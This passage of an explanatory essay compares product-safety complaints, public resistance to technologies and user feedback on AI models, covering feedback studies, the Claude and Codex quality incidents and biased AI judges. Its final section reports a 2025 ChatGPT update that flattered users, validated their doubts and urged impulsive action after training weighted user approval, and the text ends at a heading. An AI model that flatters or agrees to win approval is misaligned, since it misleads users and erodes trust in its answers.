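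However, more than one in five reviews in the test set reported a hazard, and such reviews are much rarer on Amazon. If they made up 1% of 10,000 reviews, the software would flag about 83 of the 100 that reported a hazard, along with 376 (3.8%) of the other 9,900. Only 83 of the 459 flags, or about 18%, would be correct, compared with 86% in the test.

The real share of correct flags may be higher or lower than 18%. Bhat and Culotta chose some of the test reviews by searching for words such as "hurt" and "dangerous", so the harmless ones were probably harder to recognise as harmless than ordinary reviews. When they ran the software on all 915,446 reviews, it flagged only 1.2% of them, right or wrong, so 3.8% is too high a false-alarm rate for ordinary reviews. If 1% of all reviews report a hazard and the software finds 83% of those, about 70% of its flags are correct. If only 0.3% of reviews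 report a hazard, about 21% of its flags are correct. The share depends mostly on how common hazard reports are, which the paper does not establish.

The finding about the 86 products is also weaker than it looks. They averaged 85 reviews each. At the 1.2% rate for other products, an ordinary product with that many reviews would also have about one flagged, so a single flag is poor grounds for suspecting a product. Some of the warnings were not early either. One of the paper's five examples is a review reporting that the distributor was already recalling the stroller. Still, the software flagged 2.8% of the reviews of recalled products, more than twice the rate for other products, which is the clearest evidence that it detects something real.

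In *Auto-Detection of Safety Issues in Baby Products*, Bleaney, Kuzyk and colleagues (2018) ran their software for detecting safety issues on 100,000 unlabelled Amazon reviews. People then read the 50 reviews it scored highest, and 33 of them (66%) mentioned a safety issue. The 66% figure applies only to those top-scoring reviews. In a separate test, where the same method had to find 71% of the hazards, only 34% of its flags were correct.

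Whether this accuracy is good enough depends on who has to check the flags. An investigator at the Consumer Product Safety Commission told the researchers that the agency has so few staff that it could accept at most half of the flags being false. A former investigator at Health Canada would have accepted nine false flags out of ten. An AI developer could set a similar limit by weighing the effort of reading a complaint against the harm of missing a fault.

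Both teams found that the tone of a review doesn't reliably show whether a product is dangerous. Recalled products averaged 3.8 stars and others 4.1, and nearly half of the reviews of recalled products gave five stars, probably because a defect harms only a few buyers and the rest are happy. When Bleaney and colleagues read 50 random one-star reviews, only 16% mentioned a safety issue. A complaint such as "It's cheaply made" is as negative as a review of a dangerous product without describing any danger.

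The phrases that best identified hazards for Bhat and Culotta included "emergency room", "swallow it", "snapped" and "got stuck". These work better than negative sentiment because they describe what happened. Negative sentiment shows only that a buyer was unhappy, which could be because of a high price or a late delivery. Someone searching feedback on an AI summary tool could likewise learn more from "missed my deadline" or "turned itself back on" than from "hate this".

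Searching reviews for hazard words also produces errors. The word "scream" can describe a child's pain or delight, and the software wrongly flagged one parent's comment that a product had "never had mold". Some reviewers describe an accident with another product to praise the one they are reviewing. The software also tended to miss reviews by people who noticed a danger before it hurt anyone and wrote only that something seemed flimsy.

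Food reviews raise the same difficulty as the car complaints. Boston University's *AI Can Predict Product Recalls from Customer Reviews* describes a language model that identified recalled food products with about 74% accuracy. The model then found terms associated with recalls in 20,000 other reviews, most of them for food that had never been recalled. These reviews may be false alarms, or they may point to hazards the authorities had not found, and only inspecting the food could show which.

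### How far the comparison with AI holds

A faulty switch is easier to recognise than a faulty AI feature because people agree on what a switch should do. GM's specification called for a torque, or turning force, of 20 newton-centimetres, give or take 5, and an engineer could measure whether a switch met it. No comparable figure exists for AI summaries of email. If a summary feature leaves out one deadline in 200, some people will consider it defective, while others will still prefer it to reading their own email.

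The nearest equivalent is a developer's promise, such as Tinder's promise that a retouched photo would still look like the user. When a feature breaks such a promise, complaints can establish a behaviour fault almost as firmly as a torque measurement establishes a defect in a switch. A deployment fault can be even easier to confirm, since anyone can open the settings and see whether the feature is on by default.

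NHTSA's first step, removing complaints about matters such as upholstery, is riskier for AI. "I never asked for this" may describe a deployment fault, but it sounds like a matter of taste, and a screener looking for wrong answers would probably discard it. Standard categories also work less well for software. Jones and colleagues found that events in the "Other or Unknown" category rose sharply from about 2015, mostly because faults in software, sensors and displays did not belong to any single component. Similarly, a wrong answer from an AI feature could come from the model, the deployer's instructions or the document it was processing, and the user can't tell which.

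A complaint about a 2005 Cobalt was as relevant in 2010 as in 2005, because the ignition switch in that car had not changed. An AI model can change several times a year while the feature that uses it keeps the same name. Thirty complaints spread over three versions may describe one lasting fault, or one fault that the second version fixed and another that the third introduced. GM created a similar problem when it changed the switch but kept the same part number. A company can avoid this by storing the model version with each complaint.

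Old complaints may be of limited use for a new model. In *Consumer safety complaints and organizational learning*, Sarkar and Rajagopalan (2018) studied complaints to NHTSA about cars from model years 2003 to 2011. They found that complaints helped manufacturers make later cars safer, but less so after a radical redesign, when the lessons no longer applied directly. Newly introduced models had the highest rates of safety complaints. If AI features behave similarly, a developer should watch complaints most closely just after replacing a model, when its past experience is least helpful.

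AI features can also give different users different answers to the same request, so a complaint may be right even if the developer can't reproduce it on the first try. Car faults can vary too. The ignition switch failed mainly for drivers whose knees or key rings touched it, and the 701 complaints about Honda engines describe the same symptom as an earlier investigation, but NHTSA says the causes appear to be different. A developer has an advantage over a carmaker if it has kept the user's request and the model version, because it can repeat the request 1,000 times overnight and measure how often the fault appears.

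AI features can also be repaired faster, in principle. In the product recalls of 2024, owners had brought in an average of only 73% of vehicles for repair, according to NHTSA, whereas a company can update an AI feature for everyone at once. But an update may not fix the fault. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, began a product recall in December 2025 because its cars could drive past stopped school buses. It had already finished updating the software in every affected car on 17 November. Yet in November 2026 NHTSA wrote that most of the incidents it had identified happened after that date, and it opened an investigation into whether the repair worked. Closer attention or more cars on the road may partly explain why more incidents were identified after the update, but without reports from that period, nobody would have had a reason to check the repair.

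## Public resistance to nuclear power, computers and biotechnology

A product recall deals with one defective product, but people have also resisted whole technologies, sometimes for decades. We can now check what some of those protests changed and whether the objectors were right.

In *Resistance to new technology*, Bauer (1995) compares resistance with acute pain. When someone walks on a sprained ankle, the pain signals a problem, draws their attention to the ankle, makes them judge that they shouldn't keep walking, and gets them to limp or sit down. Bauer argues that resistance affects a technological project in the same four ways: it signals a problem, redirects the developers' attention, evaluates what they are doing, and leads them to change it.

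Managers and engineers have often treated resistance as a nuisance and looked for its causes in the people who resisted. Bauer looks at its effects instead. He writes that resistance, like pain, is more reliable as a sign that someone should act than as a guide to what is wrong.

The thesis is hard to refute in this form. Bauer leaves it to developers and objectors to settle what counts as "wrong", and he considers analogies more or less fruitful rather than true or false. If people being upset is enough to show that something is wrong, no protest can be a false alarm. A developer needs a narrower claim that could be false, such as that people resist faulty technologies more often than sound ones.

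### Calling an objection a phobia

In the nineteenth century, "siderodromophobia" meant a bad reaction to railways, including mental agitation at the sight of a passing locomotive. *Technophobia* (Bauer, 1995) traces the idea of a phobia of technology from that diagnosis to the "nuclear phobia" of American energy debates and the "cyberphobia" that psychologists diagnosed in people who avoided computers in the 1980s.

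The psychologists used questionnaires to ask people, among other things, how anxious they would feel reading a computer manual and whether they agreed that society overemphasised computer education. Someone could agree with the second statement without being anxious, because it is an opinion about schools that may be correct.

When researchers gave computer-phobia tests to first-year students in 23 countries, they classed 25% of the Americans, 60% of the Japanese and 100% of the Indonesians as phobic. By comparison, the most common phobias affect at most about 8% of people in a year. The researchers had set their threshold in California, and Bauer concludes that the test mostly measured how far students differed from Californians. The researchers also relied entirely on what students wrote about themselves and did not observe their behaviour or physical reactions.

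Bauer's main objection is that a diagnosis of cyberphobia treats the user, rather than the computer, as what needs fixing. One American programme offered "cyberphobic" people relaxation training and gradual exposure to computers, which halved their phobia scores on average but did nothing to fix any confusing software. Bauer accepts that treatment may help some individuals, but he wants designers to improve the product first. A company that blames refusals of an AI feature on fear of technology makes the same mistake unless it has also checked the feature.

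### Resistance inside a Swiss bank

Bauer's own evidence comes from Raiffeisen, a Swiss cooperative of about 1,200 largely independent local banks. Between 1983 and 1991 its central office developed software to process the local banks' accounts centrally, and many local managers were reluctant to use it. Bauer analysed 134 project documents and held 25 interviews with local managers, 11 of them at banks he classed as resistant.

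Resistant managers criticized the system more thoroughly than managers who had accepted the project. They raised an average of 12.9 points about data entry, compared with 8.8, and also said more about how the system processed data and what it produced. The size of the difference is doubtful, because the published averages imply about 645 criticisms in total, while Bauer reports 510. By 1991, two years after the interviews, the designers had solved about 40% of the problems users had raised.

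That 40% is a respectable share, since the designers had no reason to spend money on imaginary problems. The other 60% may also have included valid criticisms, because the designers rejected some that the hardware could not accommodate or that would cost too much to address.

But the managers had unusual help from Bauer, who summarised their complaints in a written report and gave it to the project team. He describes this in *Resistance to Change* (1992), the doctoral thesis behind the book chapter. The team was also arguing internally about what users needed, which probably made it more receptive. The study is therefore good evidence that complaints can improve a product when someone collects them and takes them to the designers, but much weaker evidence that resistance does so by itself.

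The rest of the thesis suggests that it often does not. Resistance came up four times as often in interviews as in the project's documents, and one senior staff member refused to use the word. In a 1985 survey, 64% of local bankers said they would rather wait at least two years before deciding anything about computers. The bank published the results seven months later without comment, and the project team interpreted them as support.

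### Why some refusals become movements

*Resistance to new technology and its effects on nuclear power, information technology* (Bauer, 1995) compares how Europeans reacted to three technologies that spread after 1945. The table gives Bauer's estimates and his judgement of how strong the resistance was by the early 1990s.

| Technology | Time from first innovations to public controversy | Choice people faced | Resistance |
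|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | About 20 years | Mostly yes or no | Strongest, with mass movements in many countries |
| Information technology | 12–15 years | How much to use computers, and for what | Weakest, mostly local and individual |
| Biotechnology | 8–10 years | Which products to buy, but yes or no on releasing altered organisms or patenting life forms | Medium, with local protests |

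Bauer takes the shrinking delay as a sign that the public was becoming more sensitive to technology. Three cases are weak evidence for this, and the delay depends on which innovation it is measured from. For computing, he lists innovations from 1954 to the IBM personal computer of 1981. Later protesters could also have learned from earlier ones, which would shorten the delay even if people were no more worried than before. People objected to Google Earth's image generator in less than a day, but their objections concerned one product, so they can't be counted as a fourth case.

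The number of choices matters more for AI features. A country either builds a nuclear power station or it doesn't, so all objectors want the same outcome and have a reason to join together. Computers arrived through thousands of separate decisions, so people who resisted them had no single decision to campaign against. One person kept a typewriter, another refused a home computer and a third used the office computer as little as possible. Bauer argues that this variety can prevent refusal from becoming a movement.

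Other differences could explain the same pattern. A nuclear accident can kill people and contaminate distant countries, whereas Bauer describes the harms of computers as frequent but small. Governments ran many nuclear programmes, which made them a political issue, and nuclear power stations gave protesters a place to gather.

West Germany provides a partial test of Bauer's argument, because people there did protest in large numbers about information technology. They objected to a population census, first planned for 1983, when many feared what the state could do with computerised records. The census was compulsory and the same for everyone, so people faced a yes-or-no choice. This supports Bauer's argument, although the census was also a government project.

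Most AI features seem to follow the pattern of computers. People hide a button in one app, turn off summaries in another and keep the translation tool, without making a shared demand. When a company removes these options, as Meta did with its Instagram image tool, objectors can all demand the same thing. Data centres are more like nuclear power stations, because each needs a site and local people can try to stop it being built. Organised opposition to AI may therefore focus on data centres even if misaligned features do more harm.

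### Protests that changed the rules

According to Bauer, campaigns against nuclear power raised safety standards above anything the industry had envisaged, and companies complied to make nuclear power more acceptable. By 1980, electricity from nuclear power stations cost 5.71 times as much as in 1968, and he attributes the industry's reassessment of its economics at least partly to public scrutiny. General inflation and the industry's own accidents must have contributed too. Austrian voters rejected the finished power station at Zwentendorf in a 1978 referendum, and it never produced any energy.

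These outcomes show that the protesters had power, but not that they were right. A government can tighten rules to calm people down, and a power station that never opens has no operating record to show whether it would have been safe.

The German census is better evidence of a real fault, because a court examined the objection. In December 1983 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down parts of the census law, including a provision that let local authorities correct their population registers with census answers. The judges held that people have a right to decide, in principle, how others use their personal data. The government had to revise the law, which delayed the census until 1987. In the terms used for AI features, this was a deployment fault, because the computers worked but the state planned to use the answers for a second purpose that people had not agreed to.

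### Genetically modified food in Europe

When Bauer's book appeared in 1995, biotechnology had not yet led to mass protests in Europe, though companies were already nervous about whether shoppers would buy modified food and what the labels should say. Protests soon followed. According to Bauer and Gaskell's *Biotechnology*, the industry had assumed it only needed to satisfy regulators, but then found that public opinion was a second hurdle.

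In 2010 the European Commission reviewed 25 years of research it funded and concluded that genetically modified organisms were no riskier in themselves than conventionally bred plants. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found no substantiated evidence that food from the genetically engineered crops then on sale was less safe than other food. European opposition nevertheless continued. A 2015 European Union law let member states ban the cultivation of approved genetically modified crops, and more than half did so in all or part of their territory.

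Warnings that approved genetically modified foods were poisonous proved false, but many people were objecting to having no choice about eating them. In 1996 American soya reached Europe with modified and conventional beans mixed together, so shoppers could not tell which they were eating. That was a fault in deployment, even if the beans were safe. In the same year, two British supermarkets began selling tomato purée labelled as coming from modified tomatoes. It was cheaper than ordinary purée and sold well, which suggests that many people had no objection when they could choose.

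But the supermarkets withdrew the labelled purée in 1999 as the controversy grew, and opposition continued after the EU introduced strict labelling and tracing rules in 2004. A lack of choice therefore can't fully explain the opposition. Some people objected to companies owning patents on living things, which neither a label nor a safety test addresses. Others had stopped trusting official assurances about food after the British government acknowledged in March 1996 that "mad cow disease" had probably spread to humans. Some simply disliked the idea of modified food.

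The 2015 law reflects this mixture. Governments could not justify a ban by disputing the official assessment of environmental risk, so they had to give other grounds, such as land use, farm policy or social and economic effects. The public's rejection was poor evidence about toxicity, but it was not simply a false alarm, because it was good evidence that companies had introduced the food without giving people a choice. A developer who dismisses complaints about an AI feature because its answers tested as accurate may likewise miss what most of the objectors are complaining about.

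The safety alarm was false, but because of it, shoppers who had been happy to buy the cheaper purée could no longer get it. Nobody counted them as objecting to its withdrawal.

### Resistance that protects existing interests

The economic historian Joel Mokyr praises Bauer's critique of technophobia and agrees that people who resist technology are usually rational, but he thinks they are often protecting their own income. In *Innovation and Its Enemies*, Mokyr (1996) argues that most resistance in history came from people who stood to lose money, even when the new technology benefited society as a whole. The winners could in theory compensate the losers, but they rarely do so directly.

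European craft guilds are one of his main examples. They controlled prices, production methods and entry to the trade, and over time they used these powers to keep out innovation. Michael Thonet had invented a new way to make bentwood furniture, and nothing was wrong with his chairs, but in 1855 the cabinetmakers' guild in Vienna sued him because he was not a registered cabinetmaker. Older workers also have reason to resist, since a new machine can make their skills worthless when they have little time left to learn others. Factory owners resist less often because they can buy the new machine themselves.

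Mokyr describes a society's decision to adopt a technology as a mixture of three procedures:

G = αG<sub>M</sub> + βG<sub>D</sub> + (1 − α − β)G<sub>V</sub>

G<sub>M</sub> is the decision the market would reach, G<sub>D</sub> is the decision of a smaller group such as a parliament, a court or a panel of experts, and G<sub>V</sub> is the result of a popular vote. The weights α and β can be read as the shares of cases the market and the smaller group decide. People who expect to lose in the market have a reason to reduce α by moving the decision elsewhere. On this view, a campaign for regulation may show only that the campaigners expect customers to like the product.

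Yet Mokyr also gives a reason why people with a sound objection would do the same. Customers can vote for a product by buying it, but they can't vote against it or stop others from using it in ways that affect them, as the owners of Instagram accounts found. Mokyr accepts that resistance can be socially useful, and that some resisters want a different innovation rather than none.

Whether an objection is correct doesn't depend on the objector's interests. At Raiffeisen, managers resisted more if they enjoyed their current jobs and their bank had a large share of the local market, as Mokyr would predict. They also gave the designers the most detailed criticism. Actors who oppose AI replicas have an income to protect, but anyone could check their complaint that Meta had not asked for consent. When protesters have a lot to lose, a developer can give less weight to how loudly they protest, but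 still has to check what they describe.

### Missing, phantom and chronic pain

Bauer extends the comparison to cases where pain fails as a warning. People who can't feel pain tend to die early because they don't notice small injuries until they become serious. He suggests that the Soviet Union's suppression of protest against nuclear power may have contributed to the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 by allowing lower safety standards, but he gives no evidence for this. An AI feature that people can neither refuse nor complain about creates a similar risk.

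Protesters can be sincerely worried about a hazard that doesn't exist or that the developer has already removed, just as someone who has lost a leg can feel real pain in the missing foot. If people still share a screenshot of an absurd AI answer two years after the company corrected it, their complaints are evidence about the old version.

Finally, acute pain can become chronic if it isn't treated properly. Bauer warns that if developers ignore resistance, they may face a lasting conflict that continues for reasons separate from the original complaint. Germans protested against the census again in 1987, even though the government had changed the law. Once a dispute reaches this stage, protest is a poor measure of whether a repair has worked. Users may keep protesting after a successful repair, or stop because they are exhausted, so the developer has to test the repaired feature directly.

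## What user complaints add to automated tests of a model

Developers usually test an AI model by giving it a fixed set of questions and having software, often a second AI model, grade the answers. User complaints add information only if users notice faults that these tests miss. Complaints about single answers are a good way to check this, because researchers can see the question, the answer and the objection, and can measure whether the objection helps a model correct the answer. They can't do this when a user only hides an AI feature's button.

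### Learning from chat logs

People who get a poor answer from a chatbot often object in their next message. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied such objections in two public collections of conversations, LMSYS and WildChat. LMSYS comes from a website where people compare models, and WildChat comes from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing their chats. In about 110 conversations that the researchers labelled by hand, more than half of users' later messages contained feedback, most of it negative. Users rephrased their request, said the answer was wrong or asked the model to clarify it.

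The researchers then had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write replacements for answers that users had objected to. For one set, it was given only the question, and for the other, it was also given the old answer and the user's objection. They trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on each set and compared their scores on two benchmarks. MT-Bench has 80 short questions, and WildBench has harder questions that are about five times as long.

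Training models on answers that took account of users' objections, rather than ignoring the objections, raised MT-Bench scores in three of four comparisons. With the WildChat data, for example, Vicuna's score rose from 6.38 to 6.86. On WildBench, which has longer questions, scores fell in all four comparisons. The largest drop was Mistral's, from 51.7 to 31.8.

Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench users spell out what they want, so a model that has learned to guess unstated wishes follows their instructions less closely. The training method makes this plausible. If someone asks for a cake recipe and then adds that they can't eat eggs, GPT-4o-mini writes an egg-free recipe, and the researchers train the small model to give that recipe in reply to the original question. The small model may then learn to leave out eggs for people who never asked it to.

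The software that identified objections was also unreliable. When Liu and colleagues tested it on whole conversations, only 61% of the messages it flagged as feedback were feedback, and only 30% of those it labelled negative matched the researchers' own labels. Many of the "objections" in the training data may therefore have been ordinary follow-up questions. The study is good evidence against training a model on raw chat logs, but weaker evidence that complaints contain little information.

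### Correcting an answer with and without the complaint

In September 2026, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend tested whether a user's complaint about a model's answer helps the model correct that answer, in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They did not train any models.

The researchers put the errors in themselves so they could be sure what was wrong with each answer. They took 500 difficult questions, mostly about software, mathematics and logic, with answers from OpenAI's o3 model. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then made four copies of each answer, each with a different kind of error: a cause swapped with its effect, a crucial detail deleted, a name or number replaced with a wrong one, or a condition reversed. In one copy with a deleted detail, a database command that should remove only inactive accounts would remove every account. Human reviewers checked 64 of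 the 2,000 altered answers and confirmed that 92% of those were wrong.

Gemini also wrote three imitation complaints about each error. The most detailed one gave the fix ("You forgot to import json"), another only described the problem ("Seems like a step is missing"), and the shortest only indicated that the answer was wrong ("Broken"). Gemini 3 Flash, the larger model tested, and Qwen3-8B, the smaller one, each revised the faulty answer once with a complaint and once without. Gemini 3.1 Pro then graded whether each revision had fixed the error.

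| What the model was told | Errors fixed by the larger model | Errors fixed by the smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86% | 49% |
| That the answer was wrong | 90% | 60% |
| What the problem was | 93% | 66% |
| How to fix it | 96% | 81% |

The paper's text gives lower figures for the smaller model, 43% without a complaint and 78% with the most detailed complaint, but the gain is similar.

A complaint of just "wrong" produced about a third as much improvement as a full explanation. The larger model gained only three points, and on errors that swapped cause and effect, this complaint lowered its success rate from 85% to 80%. The researchers tried the two vaguer complaints on only about 100 questions per type of error, so that drop could be due to chance. A thumbs-down gives a developer roughly as much information as "Broken" does. Switching off a feature gives less, because it doesn't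 identify a particular answer.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues repeated the comparison on 1,000 complaints from real conversations. The larger model resolved 70% of the issues without being given the complaint and 89% with it, and the smaller model's rate rose from 26% to 53%.

These gains are harder to interpret because nobody had established the correct answers. The grader checked whether the new answer did what the user had asked for, which gives an obvious advantage to a model that has read the request. If the user was mistaken, adopting the mistake would also count as a success. The paper calls this measure an approximation for real conversations. The gains are good evidence that models can act on complaints, but the results on the faulty answers are better evidence that doing so makes answers more accurate.

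### Why an AI judge can make useful complaints look useless

Researchers often ask an AI model which of two answers is better. When Gemini 3.1 Pro judged revisions of real answers, it chose those written without the complaint more often than those written with it. For the larger model, the rates were 55% and 33%.

That isn't necessarily a mistake, because if both revisions fixed the issue, the one written without the complaint might be better in other ways. The researchers therefore looked at cases where only the revision written with the complaint fixed the issue. The judge preferred the corrected answer in 34% of these cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one.

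For the larger model, the judge chose the corrected answer in about 73 of 215 such cases, the uncorrected one in 135, and called 7 a tie. A developer who saw only these verdicts would conclude that complaints made the answers worse, and might stop collecting them.

The judge could recognise the errors in simpler comparisons. At least 96% of the time, it chose an original answer over a copy that differed only in the inserted error. But two revisions differ in many ways. Models that had seen a complaint corrected the content more often, while models that had not seen one made more changes to style, and the judge seems to have given style too much weight.

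Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found that a model is worse at judging corrections it could not have made itself. They had the larger model judge the smaller model's revisions of faulty answers, again using only cases where the complaint had made the difference. The larger model chose the corrected answer 88% of the time when it could fix the same error without help, and 72% of the time when it needed the complaint. Automated tests may therefore be less reliable on errors that a model needs a user to point out.

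This bias may explain part of the earlier, sceptical result. Liu and colleagues had also compared answers directly using a reward model, a program that scores answers. In the LMSYS data, answers written using the user's complaint scored higher than answers written from scratch only 19% of the time when the reward model was given just the original question, and 48% of the time when it was also given the complaint. But a judge who doesn't know that someone can't eat eggs has good reason to prefer the ordinary cake recipe, so some of the verdicts based on the question alone were probably right.

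The bias against corrected answers explains the benchmark scores less fully. GPT-4 graded both benchmarks, so a constant bias would not raise scores on one and lower them on the other. The bias could do that only if it were much stronger on hard questions.

### How far to trust the grading

AI models inserted the errors, wrote the imitation complaints, revised the answers and graded the results. To check the grading, human annotators assessed a sample of the revisions, and the researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

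κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>)

Here p<sub>o</sub> is how often two graders agree, and p<sub>e</sub> is how often they would agree by chance, given how often each says yes. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

Kappa, which measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce, was high (0.81) for the answers with inserted errors but only 0.24 for the real conversations. If the person and the AI each said that 80% of answers resolved the complaint, they would agree by chance 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A kappa of 0.24 would then mean that they agreed about 76% of the time.

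Real conversations are messy, but that alone may not explain a value as low as 0.24. When two members of Liu's team independently labelled feedback in real chats, their kappas ranged from 0.60 to 0.74, though their task was different and perhaps easier. The 0.24 is also imprecise because it comes from only 63 answers.

The weak agreement also affects the finding about the AI judge. The grader decided which revisions had fixed the issue, so some of the judge's apparent mistakes in real conversations may be the grader's. The answers with inserted errors provide firmer evidence, and there the judge chose the larger model's corrected answer in only 55% of 205 cases. No human checked the judge's choices, because the annotators found the long, technical answers too difficult to compare.

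### Faults and personal preferences

Don-Yehiya and colleagues did not use every complaint they found in the real conversations. In one of their examples, a user asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. A vegan recipe helps this user, but a developer shouldn't make every pasta recipe vegan.

Gemini 3 Flash judged whether addressing each complaint would improve the answer for anyone who asked the same question. Its instructions were to keep complaints about factual errors, faulty logic, safety problems and missing crucial information, and to drop matters of taste, such as "Make it shorter", and requests that depended on the user's own situation. Gemini kept 47.9% of the complaints. A human annotator reviewed 165 of its decisions, agreed with 86%, disagreed with 7% and didn't know enough about the subject to judge the rest.

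This is the closest available measurement of how often people object to a fault and how often to something that merely doesn't suit them. The complaints were spontaneous, and the sorting rule was explicit. About half of the complaints gave the developer something to fix for everyone, which is enough to make them worth reading. The other half may help explain the poor results of Liu and colleagues, who trained on complaints without removing personal requests.

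However, the filter can drop complaints about real faults. If a user tells an assistant that they are vegan and a week later it gives them a recipe with bacon, they have found a behaviour fault. The filter would probably drop their complaint, because other people asking for the recipe may want the bacon. It could also keep a mistaken complaint if the user sounded convincing.

The 47.9% figure doesn't apply to people who reject a whole feature. Everyone in these conversations had chosen to use a chatbot and was still trying to get a better answer from it. Someone who hides an assistant button on the first day hasn't asked the assistant anything, so there is no "same question" that other users might ask. The filter also has no category for deployment faults, such as a button that the company imposed on everyone.

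The share also depends on how often the model makes mistakes. If the model made half as many errors and the same people made as many personal requests as before, the share of complaints about faults would fall from 47.9% to about 31%, even though people would be just as good at noticing errors. The share is therefore not a likelihood ratio. To calculate one, researchers would also need to know how many faulty and sound answers drew no complaint.

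### Faults that users noticed before the tests did

In August and early September 2025, users of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, reported that its answers had become worse or inconsistent. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), Anthropic found that three separate bugs in the systems that run Claude had intermittently degraded its answers. In the worst hour, one of them affected 16% of requests to the Claude Sonnet 4 model. These were behaviour faults, because Claude was not working as Anthropic intended.

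One bug sent some requests to servers meant for very long conversations. Kellogg (2025), in *Anthropic full postmortem*, notes that this routing was "sticky", so a session that went to the wrong server tended to stay there. Some users therefore got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing, and an average across all users would have hidden how bad it was for the first group.

Anthropic had been testing Claude throughout, but Willison's blog post *Anthropic* quotes the company's admission that its tests "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback. A complaint sent through the product could therefore give engineers a warning and an example to examine. Anthropic's incident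 log, *Model output quality* (2025), records that the company had found the causes and put fixes in place by 12 September.

OpenAI received similar complaints that autumn about Codex, its coding assistant, although staff use and the main product statistics showed no obvious problem. The company spent a week investigating. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reported several small faults rather than one large one. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a bug made Codex switch languages mid-answer in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. OpenAI also changed its feedback command so that engineers could trace a complaint to the machine that had produced the answer.

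Some Codex users said that it had become slow, although OpenAI's measurements showed that response times had improved overall. When engineers read examples, they found that Codex was retrying some tasks and waiting longer each time, so the users were right that their tasks took too long.

Anthropic had another such episode in the spring of 2026, this time with its coding assistant, Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traces the complaints to three changes:

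- On 4 March the company reduced how long the model reasoned by default. Internal tests had shown only slightly worse results and much shorter waits.
- On 26 March it released an update with a bug that made Claude repeatedly discard its earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. The bug got past code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff.
- On 16 April it told the model to keep its answers short. Several weeks of testing had found no harm, but a broader set of tests, run after the complaints, included one in which performance fell by 3%.

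Anthropic made the first change because users complained that Claude Code thought for so long that it seemed to freeze. Others then complained that it had become less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. In the meantime, Anthropic had added notices about the setting, but most users kept the new default, so their settings alone would not have revealed the problem.

Fortune (2026) reported that several heavy users had cancelled, and a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Anthropic was also testing changes to its subscriptions and had reportedly changed its prices for businesses, so a count of cancellations would have mixed several grievances. Anthropic credited people who had used its feedback command or posted specific examples that engineers could reproduce with helping it find the faults.

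Even so, the company took weeks to find the causes. It began investigating in early March but at first could not distinguish the reports from the usual variation in feedback. The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague, general decline. Complaints became more useful once engineers could match them to a particular version and setting.

Complaints were unusually likely to be useful in these cases. Many of the users were programmers who worked with the tool for hours a day and could see whether its code ran. A parent who reads a summary of a school's message can't check it so easily. Companies also have more reason to publish a detailed investigation when they find something. After further reports about Codex in May 2026, OpenAI said it had fixed two problems but published no formal account of them, according to AI Scroll's *GPT-5.5 and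 Opus 4.7*.

Relying on complaints alone would also be a mistake. In its advice to engineers, Anthropic warns that teams without automated tests have to wait for complaints, reproduce each fault by hand and hope that the repair breaks nothing else. Teams can turn a complaint about a new fault into a permanent test, so that users don't have to report the same fault again.

Some complaints about declining quality may be false alarms. In August 2024 users said that Claude had become less helpful. Anthropic replied, in a statement quoted by Willison, that it had not changed the model and that an initial investigation had found no widespread problem. The users may have been wrong, perhaps because they had started giving Claude harder tasks or noticing mistakes they used to overlook. But a year later Anthropic's tests missed three real faults, so the initial investigation is only moderate evidence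 that nothing was wrong in 2024.

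## Faults that users like or cannot see

Programmers complained about Claude Code because they could see it failing. Some faults draw few complaints because users enjoy them or cannot notice them. In the best-documented case, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered people, after users in a trial had liked it.

### How ChatGPT came to flatter people

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version praised people excessively and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. This was a behaviour fault because OpenAI had not intended it and its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy.

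After a model has learned from large amounts of text, OpenAI trains it further in two stages. The model first learns to imitate good responses written by people or other models. In the second stage, called reinforcement learning, it writes responses to a prompt, and OpenAI scores them using several reward signals. Each signal measures something OpenAI wants, such as whether an answer is correct, safe or liked by users. OpenAI then adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

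The result depends on how much weight each signal gets. OpenAI's account gives no formula, but a weighted average of two signals shows how a new one can change what the model learns:

R = wP + (1 − w)U

R is the total reward, P is the score from the primary signal, U is the score for user approval, and w is the weight of the primary signal. Suppose someone asks about a weak business plan. In this example, which uses invented numbers, a candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If w is 0.9, the candid answer earns the higher total reward, 0.77 to 0.63. If w falls to 0.6, the flattering answer does, 0.72 to 0.68. The candid answer still scores higher on the primary signal, but that signal no longer has enough weight to decide the outcome.

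The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI wrote that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that users' ratings can also favour agreeable answers.

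Because OpenAI made these changes together, its account doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings, or whether the ratings alone would have caused it. The account is still good evidence that training on users' approval can contribute to a fault.

### Why the trial looked good

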